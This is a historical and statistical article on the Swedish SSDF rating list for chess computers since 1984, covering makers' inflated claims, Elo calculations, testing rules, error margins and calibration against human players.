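# The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) rating list since 1984

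## Chess computers and chess ratings before 1984

Svenska schackdatorföreningen, the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), is a society of hobbyists who play chess computers and programs against one another and publish the results as a rating list. The list ranks them by playing strength, on the kind of scale that chess federations use for people. It first appeared in 1984, and the edition dated 31 December 2023 is based on 164,540 games by 440 computers.

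The machines on the first lists were consumer goods. Buyers had almost no way to find out how well a machine played, because makers exaggerated its strength and independent tests were scarce.

### Dedicated chess computers and their buyers

A dedicated chess computer is a machine that only plays chess, with its own processor, a built-in program and usually a board. Fidelity Electronics, an American maker of hearing aids, released the first one in 1976, according to the Computer History Museum's *Sensory Chess Challenger*. Owners of the early models typed each move on a keypad, read the reply off a display and moved the pieces for both sides by hand. From 1980 Fidelity sold boards with pressure sensors, which let the owner enter a move by pressing the piece down on its old square and then on its new one. An $800 wooden board had magnets in the pieces and switches under the squares, so the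 owner only had to move the piece.

The first machines were very weak. International Players Chess News' *A History of Chess Computers* (1986) describes some that could not castle, promote a pawn or capture en passant properly, and one whose board had the letters and numbers along the wrong edges. People still bought them, and Computer History Museum's *Computer Chess Boards* attributes the instant success of Fidelity's Chess Challenger to novelty. Strength then rose quickly. The magazine's estimates, on the American rating scale and at tournament speed, are as follows.

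| Machine | Year | List price | Estimated rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fidelity Chess Challenger 1 | 1976–78 | under $400 | below 1000 |
| Fidelity Sensory Chess Challenger 8 | 1980 | about $100 | just over 1200 |
| SciSys Chess Champion Mark V | 1981 | $398 | nearly 1600 |
| Fidelity Prestige Challenger | 1982 | $1,295 | nearly 1800 |
| Novag Constellation | 1983 | $200 | about 1700 |
| Novag Super Constellation | 1984 | $400 | 2018 (official) |

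On that scale, a club player might be rated 1500, an "expert" 2000 and a master 2200. The estimates come from people who knew the machines well and apparently also sold them, since the article lists prices for used and rebuilt units. The article also noticeably favors Novag.

Most buyers never played in tournaments. They bought the machine as a toy or a present, and by 1985 any of the top models would beat them every time. Tournament players wanted a sparring partner, so the advertised rating mattered to them. International Players Chess News advised them to buy a machine at least one full class above themselves (a class is 200 points in the United States), because a player learns from an opponent who usually wins. If a machine advertised at 1800 really played at 1600, a player rated 1600 who bought it got an opponent of only equal strength.

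Makers at first labelled levels of play "expert" on machines that rated below 1000, and the magazine thought they simply did not know what chess players meant by the word. By the end of 1981 they did know, but they kept exaggerating because a firm that printed the true figure alone would have made its machine look like the weakest in the shop. The best models from Fidelity, Applied Concepts, SciSys and Novag all played at a little under 1600, while most of the makers advertised 1700 to 1799. In late 1985 Novag still claimed more than 2200 for the Super Constellation, whose official rating was 2018, and Fidelity added about 200 points to the rating of its cheap Excellence.

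Makers could partly justify their advertised ratings by the time control, since the ratings often made sense only in fast games. In serious tournaments of the time, each side had two hours for its first 40 moves, about three minutes a move. Against people, the newer machines did much better in blitz, where the whole game takes minutes, and International Players Chess News put the difference at up to 200 points. Novag's Constellation 3.6, a faster version of the 1983 machine, came close to its advertised 2000 at blitz but was barely over 1800 at tournament speed. A chess computer's rating therefore needs a stated time control.

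Official tests could have settled the matter, but most manufacturers avoided them. The United States Chess Federation (USCF) ran a rating service for computers, and by late 1985 only Novag had used it. The other companies feared bad publicity from a poor result. Computers did enter ordinary American tournaments, but the federation could not check that they were the same as the models sold in shops, so it classed them all as experimental. Many of them ran faster than any model on sale.

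Magazines were the only remaining source of advice. In *Welchen Schachcomputer zu Weihnachten?*, a Christmas guide for the German magazine *Europa-Rochade*, Ketterling (1984) doubted that anyone could still keep track of all the chess computers on sale. Ketterling promised advice based on thorough tests but said there was no room to print the individual results, so readers had to take the verdicts on trust.

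Even today, the ratings given for one program can differ widely. The Computer History Museum's *Micros Become Masters* gives Sargon, a program by Dan and Kathe Spracklen, a rating of 1736 in 1980 on a Z80 microprocessor. International Players Chess News placed the Spracklens' Sargon 2.5, the strongest machine program of about that date, at 1400 to 1500. The version, rating scale or speed of play may differ, but the ratings alone are not enough to tell which.

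### How the machine chooses a move

A chess computer plays its first moves from an opening book, a store of standard moves that need no calculation. After that, it searches by generating every legal move in the position, commonly about forty, then every reply to each move, then every answer to each reply. A single move by one side is called a ply. A full search of six plies, or three moves for each player, would reach 40 to the sixth power, or about four billion, positions. No home machine of 1980 could examine that many in three minutes, so the program skips moves that cannot affect its decision. Once it finds a reply that refutes a candidate move, it does not examine the other replies to that move. At the end of each remaining line, the program scores the position, mainly by counting the pieces in units of a pawn and adding smaller amounts for how well they stand. It then works backwards,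 assuming that each side chooses its best move, and plays the move that leads to the best score it can force.

A chess program plays better on a faster processor because it examines more positions in the same three minutes. It searches further ahead and finds threats and winning combinations that it would just miss on a slower processor. Each doubling of speed brings a modest gain, since every extra ply multiplies the work several times. The older rule of thumb was 100 rating points per doubling, from an experiment in which the program Belle played against itself at different settings. Göran Grottling, the Swedish journalist who started the SSDF list, discussed the gain in *Interview mit dem Interviewer Göran Grottling über die Schwedische Rating-Liste* (Mally, 1990). He preferred 70 to 80 points based on the Swedish evidence, though the nine pairs of fast and slow versions then available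 averaged 88.

Chess computers improved through better programs as well as faster processors. In 1984 Novag raised the Constellation's speed from 2.0 to 3.6 MHz, and International Players Chess News raised its rating from about 1700 to just over 1800. The Super Constellation followed within months. Its processor was only 0.4 MHz faster, which would rarely allow it to search even one ply deeper, but the magazine rated it close to 200 points higher. Most of that gain came from the program, which David Kittinger had expanded from 16 to 56 kilobytes.

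### The Elo rating

Arpad Elo, an American physics professor, devised the rating system that most chess federations use. An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, and the difference between two ratings predicts how the players will share the points. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. If one player stands d points above the other, that player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

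| Rating difference d | Expected score of the stronger side |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |

A player with a 200-point advantage should thus take about 76 points from 100 games, in whatever mixture of wins and draws.

The formula also works in reverse, which is how an unrated machine gets a rating. A score of E implies a rating difference of d = 400 × log₁₀(E / (1 − E)). In the Super Constellation's official test, ten ordinary production machines played 40 games against people whose ratings averaged 1982, and scored 22 points, or 55%. The formula gives a difference of 35 points for that score, and so a rating of 2017. Elo's printed table, which is based on a slightly different curve, gives 36 points, and so the official rating of 2018.

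Forty games is a small sample. Luck alone could shift the result by about 100 points in either direction, so the test supports a range from strong club player to near-master better than it supports a rating of 2018. People also adapt to a machine. International Players Chess News estimated that someone who regularly played computers would find a new model about 100 points weaker than its rating, and perhaps another 50 weaker after many games against it. The magazine's experienced testers put the Super Constellation in the 1900s.

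The formula uses only the rating difference d, so adding 300 points to every rating in a group of players changes none of its predictions. If machine A scores 64% against machine B, A is rated 100 points higher, but their games fit ratings of 1500 and 1400 as well as they fit 2100 and 2000. More games among computers make the estimated differences more precise, but no number of these games can determine the level of the whole scale.

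In a set of questions and answers from 1995, SSDF acknowledged that testing computers only against each other yields relative ratings, valid only within that group. Setting the list's absolute level required outside results, which the association took from several hundred games between computers and rated human players in serious tournaments.

"Rated people" must also mean people in a particular country, because each national federation rates its own members from their games with one another. Two national scales can therefore drift apart, just as the ratings of computers that play only each other can drift from both. SSDF used the Swedish scale. It estimated that American ratings were about 150 points higher than Swedish ones for the same strength, perhaps more below 2000 and less above it. Pribut (1995), in *rec.games.chess.computer FAQ*, a guide for an internet discussion group, put Elo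 ratings such as the Swedish ones anywhere from 50 to 250 points below American ones. Pribut advised readers to add 180 points, but converted the 2431 of Genius, that year's leading program, to about 2650, an increase of 219.

The Super Constellation's rating of 2018 would be about 1870 in Sweden by SSDF's estimate, and between 1770 and 1970 by Pribut's range. Both conversions were made a decade after the machine came out, so they can only be rough for 1984. An American who read a Swedish rating as an American one could easily misjudge a machine by most of a rating class.

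### PLY and the founding of the SSDF

Johan Enroth, an entrepreneur, founded the Swedish section of the International Computer Chess Association (ICCA) in 1979 and became its first chairman, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Johan Enroth*. He also started a magazine that year, PLY, named after the unit of search depth. The web page *SSDF* (2012) describes these beginnings more modestly, as a subscription group for the magazine. The section also held microcomputer tournaments in Stockholm in 1979, 1980 and 1981, which Chess Programming Wiki's *SSDF* attributes to the association's forerunner.

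Enroth, the founder of PLY, also had a commercial interest in the field it covered. A photograph caption in a Swedish chess magazine of November 1982 named him and the programmer Ulf Rathsman as the constructors of Conchess, a "Swedish-made" chess computer. According to International Players Chess News, Conchess came on the market that year in three models, at $250 to $400 and with a strength of about 1600. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Lars Hjörth*, Hjörth worked on the Conchess program with Rathsman, had ties to Enroth's company, Systemhuset, and later wrote the software that computes the Swedish ratings. Elo's arithmetic leaves little room for favouritism, and anyone with the match results can repeat it. A commercial interest could instead do harm in the playing and reporting of games, and the SSDF came to refuse results from anyone with a business stake in computer chess.

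The SSDF dates from 1984, and Thoralf Karlsson was its chairman from then until 2013. The association's stated purpose was to coordinate Swedish interest in computer chess and to publish PLY, which became its official magazine and, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *PLY*, lasted until 1998.

By then PLY had printed the results of games between computers for years. Its readers could see the score of each match, but they had no common scale for comparing machines across matches. Grottling told Mally that he and his colleagues kept wondering how many rating points separated machines such as Fidelity's Prestige and the SciSys Mark V. By the American magazine's estimates, the gap was about 200 points, which meant the Prestige would be expected to score three points out of every four. In 1984 Grottling worked out a Swedish estimate by applying Elo's table to the results PLY had collected.

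## How the first lists were made: testers, match rules and arithmetic

Grottling told Mally that he spent many evenings calculating the first list with pencil, paper and a pocket calculator. Fidelity's Prestige ranked first, and the result seemed to agree quite well with his own experience of the machines. He rang Thoralf Karlsson, the chairman, who was enthusiastic, and PLY printed the list in its next issue.

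Calculating the ratings by hand is laborious. Each machine's rating depends on its opponents' ratings, which depend on the ratings of their own opponents, so changing one number means going back over the others. The work was soon done by computer, and by 1990 Lars Hjorth's program produced the whole list in seconds on an Atari ST home computer.

Grottling, who worked for the daily newspaper *Göteborgs-Posten*, also wrote about the problem for readers abroad. Chessprogramming wiki's *Göran Grottling* lists two early articles in the *ICCA Journal*, "The Truth about their Strength" (1984) and "How to Bracket the Truth in Playing Strength" (1985). At first he was annoyed that foreigners took so little notice of all the games played in Sweden. By 1990 several foreign magazines carried the list, and he was a little embarrassed by how seriously people took it. Karlsson took over managing the list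 in 1990.

### The match rules

SSDF members played the games at home, on their own machines or on ones lent by the association or a vendor. The normal test was a 20-game match between two computers, which alternated colours. Every game had to be played at the tournament time control, because ordinary human ratings also come from games at that speed. The association listed blitz results separately. The notes to *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2019-12* (2019) give the same control 35 years later, with a further hour for each 20 moves after the first 40.

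Testers left each machine on its default settings unless the maker advised otherwise, and chose the "tournament" opening book if there was one. They did not look for better settings because, SSDF explained, telling settings apart would take hundreds of games with each one, and nobody had time for that. Two PC programs had to run on separate PCs, because on a shared one neither could calculate during its opponent's turn.

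A new machine was supposed to play as many different opponents as possible, mainly ones of similar strength but also some old ones. The old ones were useful because programmers tested their products against current rivals, and sometimes tuned the opening book to beat them, but were less likely to own the old programs that SSDF members had in their closets. In practice the pairings depended on which machines and programs the members owned. To play a dedicated machine against a PC program, the organiser had to find a member with access to both.

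The SSDF regarded matches between opponents more than 400 points apart as meaningless, and Elo's formula shows why. In an even match of 20 games, scoring 11 instead of 10 changes the implied rating difference from 0 to 35 points. Near the 400-point limit, scoring 19 instead of 18 changes it from 382 to 512, so one lucky game has almost four times the effect. A 20–0 score implies no finite difference. Testers did play matches close to the limit. In the April 1995 match scores that Pribut reproduced, the program Genius 3.0 on a 486 PC beat the Mephisto Polgar machine, rated 395 points lower, by 19–1.

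Testers could stop a game before mate once the outcome was beyond doubt, but the SSDF did not accept the early draws that grandmasters often agree to. Gunnar Blomstrand, one of the most productive testers, usually played on until one computer's own evaluation showed it ten pawns behind. Grottling admitted that testers sometimes misjudged a position or stopped too early. He expected such mistakes to cancel out over hundreds of games, as long as the tester was not trying to favour anyone.

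Chess computers sometimes repeated an earlier game move for move. The tester let the game run and counted it again. The association argued that a program stupid enough to lose the same game several times deserved the losses, and that repeated wins were as likely as repeated losses. The second argument means that repeats should not systematically raise or lower ratings, but a repeated game adds no new information. A 20-game match with five exact repeats has only 15 distinct games, so a margin of error calculated from 20 games is too narrow.

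The rules for getting onto the list became stricter over time. By 1995 a computer needed 100 games, but the list in *Kamsky in Tilburg* (Alliot, 1990), a post to an internet discussion group, included one machine with only 44. Old machines were later dropped from the printed list to save space. The first list of 1995 showed only 59 of its 136 computers, though the games of the other 77 stayed in the calculation.

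### The testers

In 1990 the members played 300 to 400 games a month. Around ten people supplied about 90% of the results, or roughly one game a day each. The first 40 moves of a game could take four hours, and many testers ran two or sometimes three games at once. Grottling described the keenest testers as bachelors and pensioners, along with some disabled people who had found a new purpose in the work. Hans Hultqvist, who used a wheelchair after a traffic accident, had played more than 2,000 games.

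By the end of 1994, 132 testers had played well over 40,000 games in eleven years. One of them had contributed a single game and another 5,770. Forty people were active during 1994, and the busiest played over 700 games that year, usually three at a time on six computers.

The system depended on the testers' honesty. The manager of the list regularly telephoned them to collect results and suggest the next matches, and Grottling thought he could tell from these calls whether someone's enthusiasm was real. Testers had to keep written records of their games, and PLY printed the tester's name with every result. The main safeguard was that several people usually tested the same machine, so a tester who kept reporting low scores for one programmer's products would stand out. A single odd match proved little, since 20 games between machines of similar strength can produce almost any score. But the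 SSDF would have been very suspicious if a tester had reported a 15–5 win for the old Super Constellation over Genius on a Pentium.

These comparisons did not help when only one person owned the machine, which happened at least once. A tester with the only computer of its type in Sweden reported extraordinarily good results, and the computer's rating climbed from list to list. Grottling and his colleagues could not confirm the results and eventually stopped using the tester, though Grottling was sorry to lose an enthusiast. By 1990 the computer was no longer on the list, and he still did not know whether the results were correct. He thought that if the man had lied, it was simply because he had become too fond of his computer to watch it lose.

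Outsiders occasionally accused the Swedes of bias. An article in *Modul*, the Austrian magazine that ran Mally's interview, hinted that they put Novag's machines at a disadvantage, on purpose or through incompetence. Grottling replied that the article was almost word for word the same as a letter he had recently received from the head of Novag.

### From scores to ratings

According to the SSDF, Hjorth's program calculated the average rating of each computer's opponents and the points the computer had scored. Elo's formulas then gave the rating. The association's website still described the method this way at the end of 1999, when Laight (1999, *Chess Tiger*) copied the passage into a forum discussion.

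One line of the December 2023 list is enough to show the steps. Sandin (2023), in *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31*, gives the Mephisto London 68020, a dedicated machine, 171 games and a score of 68% against opponents who averaged 1957. The formula turns 68% into a difference of

400 × log₁₀(0.68 / 0.32) = 131 points

and 1957 + 131 = 2088. The printed rating is 2089. Rounding easily accounts for the missing point, because "68%" could be anything from 67.5% to 68.5%, a range worth about eight points.

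The older lists used a slightly different curve. By April 1995 the program Hiarcs 3.0, on a 90 MHz Pentium, had scored 76 points from 114 games against opponents with an average rating of 2269. The formula above gives it a rating of 2389, but the list has 2391. The normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve behind Elo's original table, gives exactly 2391 with a standard deviation of 283 points. The two curves give nearly the same result for ordinary scores, but for a score of 95% the normal curve gives a rating difference of 465 points and the newer formula 512.

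Averaging the opponents' ratings is a more serious shortcut. Suppose a program whose true rating is 2300 plays 20 games against opponents rated 2300 and 20 against opponents rated 1900. It should score 10 points in the first group and about 18.2 in the second, or 70% overall. The average opponent is rated 2100, and a 70% score puts the program 151 points higher, at 2251. The gap between the two groups of opponents therefore lowers its rating by about 50 points. For the same reason, a weak program's rating comes out too high.

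The effect on real entries could be much smaller. Hiarcs 3.0 had played mostly strong PC programs, plus 19 games against the much weaker Novag Sapphire. Calculating its expected score separately against each opponent gives a rating of 2399 for its 76 points, eight higher than the printed rating.

These steps do not reproduce every rating on the lists. Stockfish 16, a newcomer on the 2023 list, scored 115 points in 200 games against opponents with an average rating of 3523, which gives a rating of about 3576. The list has 3582, and the SSDF's description of its method does not explain the difference.

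### The margin of error

The SSDF printed a 95% range beside each rating. The range for the London 68020 is +60/−53, and we can work out where those numbers come from.

If every game is either a win, worth 1, or a loss, worth 0, and the chance of winning is 68%, the variance of a single result is 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.2176. The standard error of the average over 171 games is the square root of 0.2176/171, or 3.6 percentage points. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors, or 7 percentage points, each way. Around a score of 68%, each percentage point is worth about 8 rating points, so the margin is about ±56 rating points.

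Converting the two ends of the range, 75% and 61%, separately gives margins of +60 and −53, which match the printed ones. The upper margin is larger because the same change in score corresponds to more rating points the further the score is from 50%.

But many chess games are draws, and these make the results less scattered, because half a point is closer to the average than either a win or a loss. If a share D of the games are drawn and the average score is p, the variance of one game is

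p(1 − p) − D/4

The SSDF's margins leave out the last term. The list does not give the number of draws, so the London's true margin is unknown, but an independent calculation with assumed draw rates shows how much the term can affect it.

| Share of games drawn | 95% margin, London 68020 |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | ±56 |
| 20% | ±49 |
| 40% | ±41 |
| 60% | ±31 |

The printed margins are therefore too wide, especially where draws are common. If 60% of Stockfish 16's 200 games were drawn, its sampling margin would be about ±30, compared with the printed +50/−48. Repeated games and errors in the opponents' ratings add uncertainty that the printed margins do not include.

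The SSDF's earlier margins, on the list that Alliot posted in November 1990, depend only on the number of games. Each is 554 divided by the square root of that number, rounded. The 554 is 1.96 times Elo's 283 points, which treats each game as a direct measurement of the rating difference. The resulting margins are about right for evenly matched computers if a little over a third of the games are drawn, but far too narrow for lopsided scores. The Mephisto Portorose 68030 scored 85% in 183 games and had a printed margin of ±41, which would be right only if it had lost almost none of them. By 1993 the printed margins were unequal above and below the rating, as in the later method.

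Grottling complained that readers ignored the margins and drew wild conclusions from differences of 10 or 20 points, or else treated the margins as absolute limits. He pointed out that about one computer in 20 should lie outside its range, possibly far outside, and that nobody could say which one. The difference between two ratings is even less certain, because both may be off. In April 1995 Genius 3.0 stood 14 points above MChess Pro 4.0 on the same class of PC, but the margin on that difference was about ±47. PLY allowed other magazines to quote the list only if they included the margins and the numbers of games, but several left them out.

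The association once considered 40 games between two computers a lot, but it later warned that two equal machines "may well" produce 28–12 in one series and 12–28 in the next. The warning is sound, but the example is exaggerated. Even without draws, a score at least that lopsided should occur in about one series in 60, and such a reversal in about one pair of series in 7,000.

### Mephisto Polgar and other new entries

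The SSDF's own example of a rating that missed was Mephisto Polgar, a dedicated machine running at 5 MHz.

| List | Games | Rating | Printed margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First rating, 1989 | 94 | 2057 | ±57 |
| November 1990 | 483 | 1949 | ±25 |
| April 1995 | 1,693 | 1973 | ±17 |

Polgar's first and last ratings were 84 points apart, so the association concluded that it was one of the few computers just outside their 95% range. Grottling had already defended the first rating to Mally as bad luck, saying he had warned readers when he published it that the early results looked too good to be true.

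The SSDF also moved the level of the whole list, which complicates this example. The wiki page *SSDF* records a lowering of about 70 points in 1989 but does not give the month. Grottling said that he adjusted the level every autumn. If Polgar's first rating came out before the 1989 adjustment, the adjustment accounts for about 70 of the 84 points in the fall, and the remaining 14 are trivial. If it came out afterwards, the adjustment explains none of the fall.

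By November 1990, Polgar had already dropped 108 points. Its later rise of 24 was probably part of a general drift, since Fidelity's Mach III gained 13 points over the same period and the Psion program on an Atari gained 34. If Polgar's first rating came before the lowering, only 38 points are left to explain, well within the margin. If it came after, all 108 are left, nearly twice the printed margin, and luck should very rarely produce a miss that big. The drop is also well outside the wider margin of about ±72 that the later method would have given. So the lowering seems to have played a part, but Grottling, who set the level himself and presumably knew when he had changed it, blamed the early results. Without the month of the first rating, Polgar is a poor example of either explanation.

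Mephisto Gideon, a PC program, is a more ordinary case. It entered the list in 1993 at 2319 after 176 games, with a range of 2266 to 2378. After 393 games its rating was 2280, still within that range, and the SSDF saw no need to explain the drop.

Readers suspected that new computers' ratings always started too high and then fell. In early 1994 the SSDF checked the 28 programs that had joined the list since the autumn of 1991, and found that 14 had risen and 14 had fallen. The King, running on a plug-in card called the ChessMachine, had lost 72 points, but Zarkov 2.5 had gained 65 and Chessmaster 3000 had gained 51.

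This answers the claim about new computers in general, but not about the ones at the top, which were the ones buyers cared about. The SSDF noticed that most of the programs that fell had high ratings and put this down to pure chance. But programs that enter near the top should be expected to fall, because they are usually strong and also somewhat lucky in their first games, and the luck does not last. The same thing was still happening in 2023, when the leading program, Lc0, lost 24 points after another 300 or so games and Sandin remarked that it had not kept up its strong start.

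The SSDF also found that the list got "squeezed" as games accumulated, with the top and bottom ratings moving closer together. It was not sure why, but suspected a flaw in Elo's system. Some squeezing would be expected as luck evened out over more games, because the most extreme early ratings are the most likely to contain large errors. Hjorth's program could have added to it by averaging opponents' ratings, a shortcut that lowers a strong machine's rating and raises a weak one's as they meet a wider range of opponents. That would be a fault in how the program applied Elo's curve, not necessarily in the curve itself. The association did not report the size of the squeeze, so it is impossible to tell how much each cause contributed.

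### Games or test positions

Some of *Modul*'s readers wanted to replace the Swedish list with a set of test positions. The tester sets up a position with a known best move and sees whether and how quickly the computer finds it. This takes an afternoon instead of months, and anybody can repeat it.

Grottling enjoyed such tests and thought they were useful for profiling a program, for instance by showing whether it was good at tactics or endgames. But he knew of no test that measured overall strength as reliably as the list. He saw no way to decide how much the endgame positions in a test should count relative to the tactical ones, whereas in a game the result determines how much each matters.

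Grottling also argued that every move of a real game is a kind of test position, so 100 games are worth about 6,000 positions. This overstates the value of games, because many moves are forced or obvious, and 60 moves produce only one result, whereas a well-chosen position gives an answer each time. He said a test had to be very accurate to be worth doing, because he could guess a new Saitek program's rating without testing by assuming it would be 25 to 50 points better than the last one. That standard was awkward for the list, since a margin of ±25 points takes nearly 800 games by the SSDF's later method.

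His better argument was that programmers read the magazines too. Once a test was public, they could adapt a program to it or store the positions and solutions in the opening book. Tuning a program against 40 different opponents was far more work. *The Bratko Kopec Test Recalibrated*, a study that derived ratings from a well-known set of positions, found considerable discrepancies between those ratings and the Swedish ones, and raised the possibility that programmers had trained their programs on the set.

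## Setting the level against Swedish tournament players, 1984 to the mid-1990s

Games between computers gave the SSDF the differences between ratings on its list, but to set the level it needed games against people with Swedish ratings. Its members entered chess computers in serious tournaments and compared the results with the list. Grottling thought these were the games that really mattered. He told Mally that games between computers had no justification of their own and were a substitute for games against people, because nobody could organise enough of those. He said he would disown the list if he ever became convinced that games between computers had no bearing on how the machines did against people.

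The SSDF's description of its method omits the details of this step, but the calculation has to work roughly as follows. Suppose a machine is rated 1950 on the list and scores 9 points from 20 tournament games against people whose ratings average 1920. A score of 45% puts it 35 points below them, at 1885, so on this evidence the list is 65 points too high. The association averages the estimates from all the machines, giving more weight to those that played more games, and moves every entry up or down by the result.

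*Physical Strength and Chess Expertise* (Sonas, 2003) quotes an August 2000 statement by Thoralf Karlsson on the games used to set the level. The association had used tournament games against Swedish players from the start and had sometimes discarded older ones. From the summer of 1991 it based the level on 337 games played between 1987 and 1991, and it had not managed to play any more since. So when SSDF cited several hundred such games in 1995, even the newest were about four years old. It admitted at the time that meaningful games against people were getting harder to arrange as the programs improved.

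Grottling said in 1990 that more and more players objected to computers in their tournaments, and that the Austrians had run into the same problem. The players who still agreed to face computers may not have been typical, since some were probably enthusiasts who had a machine at home and knew its weaknesses.

### What 15 games can show

For any single machine the evidence was very thin. Grottling mentioned ratings that rested on only 9 or 15 games against people.

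If a machine scores 50% in 15 games with no draws, the standard error of its score is 12.9 percentage points. The 95% range then runs from about 25% to 75%, which corresponds to a rating between 194 points below the opponents and 194 above. If a third of the games are drawn, the margin shrinks to about 153 points.

| Games against people | 95% margin, no draws | 95% margin, one third drawn |
| --- | --- | --- |
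| 9 | ±271 | ±207 |
| 15 | ±194 | ±153 |
| 100 | ±69 | ±56 |
| 337 | ±37 | ±30 |

Even allowing for the draws, a machine rated 1900 after 15 games could have a true rating anywhere from about 1750 to 2050. Of the 57 machines on the list Alliot posted in 1990, 34 were rated in that range.

Grottling knew that the uncertainty was enormous. He thought the human results agreed quite well with the list, or at least did not contradict it. They did not, but with margins this wide, 15 games could reveal an error only if a machine's rating was very far off.

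The pooled games are much better evidence. Together, the 337 games establish the average level to within 30 to 40 points, provided that the human ratings were sound and that people played computers about as well in 1987 as in 1991. This precision applies only to the average of the machines that took part.

### The lowerings of 1985 to 1989

Every correction on record from these years was downward. The wiki page *SSDF* gives the amounts, taken from the association's own history.

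| Year | Lowering, in points | Total so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1985 | 49 | 49 |
| 1985, second lowering | 23 | 72 |
| 1986 | 17–22 | 89–94 |
| 1987 | about 3 | 92–97 |
| 1988 | about 18 | 110–115 |
| 1989 | about 70 | 180–185 |

A machine whose results stayed the same would have lost about 180 rating points in five years. At the 1984 level, a Swedish player with the same rating as the machine could expect to score 50% against it. After the last of these corrections, the same player should have expected to score 74%. Ratings from different years before 1990 are therefore comparable only if the reader adds the corrections back.

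Mally asked why the level had kept falling, and Grottling offered two explanations. The SSDF might have started too high in 1984, or there may have been what he called a "time effect": more players had got used to computers, so a machine could no longer earn a high rating as easily as in 1984.

If the starting level was wrong, it should have needed one large correction, or a few that got smaller as more games came in. That fits the first years well, when the cuts shrank from 72 points in 1985 to about 3 in 1987, but it doesn't fit 1989, when the largest cut came five years after the start. If players were learning, the level should have kept sinking for as long as they learned, though probably more evenly than it did.

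The removal of old games, which Karlsson mentioned, may explain the jump. The games of 1984 and 1985 kept the average high because the machines had played them against people with little experience of computers. Removing them all at once would have made the list reflect several years of human learning in a single step. Karlsson did not say when the association did this, but the 1991 level used no games from before 1987, so the association must have dropped the earliest ones by then, plausibly in the autumn of 1989.

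Both causes may have contributed to the 180 points, but the records don't allow a clean split.

By 1990 Grottling considered the level realistic, at least by Swedish standards and at tournament speed. He said the computers were much stronger relative to people in faster games, and weaker in correspondence chess, where a player may think for days.

He also expected the next autumn's adjustment to be the first upward one, by about 10 points. It is unclear whether this happened. The wiki's table has no entry for 1990, but it contains no rises at all and may list only the cuts. Alliot posted his list in late November, but it seems to be the spring list again, because the Mephisto Dallas 68020 is in tenth place with 1994 points, exactly as in the summer issue of *Modul* that carried the interview.

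The list of April 1995 in Pribut's guide gives another way to check. Four old machines appear on both lists.

| Machine | 1990 | April 1995 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fidelity Elite 68030 | 2120 | 2122 | +2 |
| Fidelity Mach III | 1981 | 1994 | +13 |
| Mephisto Polgar, 5 MHz | 1949 | 1973 | +24 |
| Psion on an Atari | 1848 | 1882 | +34 |

They gained 18 points on average, a bit more than Grottling's rise, but the weaker the machine, the more it gained. A change of level would have lifted all four equally. The gap between the Elite and the Psion shrank from 272 points to 240, which looks more like the "squeeze" that the SSDF noticed as games accumulated. A rise of 10 points is unconfirmed but could easily be hidden in these figures, and since Karlsson dated the unchanged level from the summer of 1991, some last adjustment may have come then.

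### Did games between computers exaggerate the differences?

The most serious objection to the Swedish method came from two editors of *Computer Chess Reports*, an American quarterly that published its own ratings of machines and programs. Raising or lowering every rating by the same amount does not change the gaps between machines. If those gaps are too wide, an adjustment that corrects the average machine's rating will still leave the best machines rated too high and the worst too low.

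Enrique Irazoqui, a former editor, believed that constant play between computers made differences in strength look twice as large as they were. If so, two machines 200 points apart on the Swedish list would be only 100 points apart in games against people. Based on the list, the stronger machine should score 76% against the weaker one. But against people of the weaker machine's strength, it should score only 64%. Larry Kaufman, an International Master who was the editor in 1990, put the factor at 1.25. The 200 points would then be worth 160 against people, and the stronger machine should score 72%.

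Sonas gives a good reason to suspect some effect of this kind, using later programs as an example. If one computer searches 17 moves ahead and another only 15 or 16, the first finds everything the second does and a little more, which gives it a big advantage. The extra depth matters less against a human, who isn't looking nearly that far ahead anyway. People also beat computers, and lose to them, for other reasons, such as a long-term plan that neither program would detect.

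How much this mattered for a computer depends on how far its rating was from those of the machines that set the level. If the games against humans had made the list exactly right at 1900, the true ratings against people would be as follows.

| Entry | On the list | If the factor is 1.25 | If the factor is 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novag Super Constellation, 1990 | 1694 | 1735 | 1797 |
| Mephisto Portorose 68030, 1990 | 2248 | 2178 | 2074 |
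| Genius 3.0 on a Pentium, 1995 | 2439 | 2331 | 2170 |

In 20 games against a strong Swedish player rated 2100, the Portorose, then the best machine on the market, should score 14 points if the list is right and about 12 if Kaufman is right. If Irazoqui is right, it should score about 9, which would make the player the favourite.

Grottling rejected the factor of two because he had found no evidence for it in the Swedish results. He would not call Kaufman entirely wrong, and could imagine that the effect existed, but he thought it was weaker than Kaufman assumed.

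The number of games makes this a reasonable position. If machines averaging 1800 on the list had played half of the 337 human games, and machines averaging 2000 the other half, each half would give an average level with a margin of 43 to 53 points, depending on the draws. The measured gap between the groups would then have a margin of roughly 60 to 75 points. If Irazoqui were right, the gap would be near 100 points instead of 200, and the SSDF should notice. If Kaufman were right, it would be near 160, and the 40-point difference would be within the margin. The real games may well have covered a narrower range, and in 1990 the SSDF did not yet have them all, so even the verdict on Irazoqui is less secure than this example suggests.

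Grottling also made a weaker argument, that the list showed almost exactly the differences theory predicted between fast and slow versions of the same program. His best case is the Portorose. Its 68030 version ran about 3.6 times as fast as the 68020 version, which was twice as fast as the 68000. Grottling expected gaps of 144 and 80 points, and on the 1990 list they were 132 and 95. He said that if the Fidelity Excellence had ever rated lower at 4 MHz than at 3 MHz, something would have been wrong with the testing.

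This is a fair check on the testers, but it can't test Irazoqui's objection, because the theory itself came from games between computers. If such games double every rating difference, they also double the predicted gain from a faster processor, so prediction and result will still agree.

Exaggerated rating differences would also help explain why the association lowered the list, though Grottling did not mention them when Mally asked about the reductions. The machines that played people got stronger from year to year. If their average on the list rose by 200 points over the period and Kaufman's factor applied, their results against people improved by only 160 points, and the association had to lower the whole list by 40 to match. With Irazoqui's factor, the reduction would be 100 points. Regular adjustments kept the level about right for the current machines, whatever the factor was.

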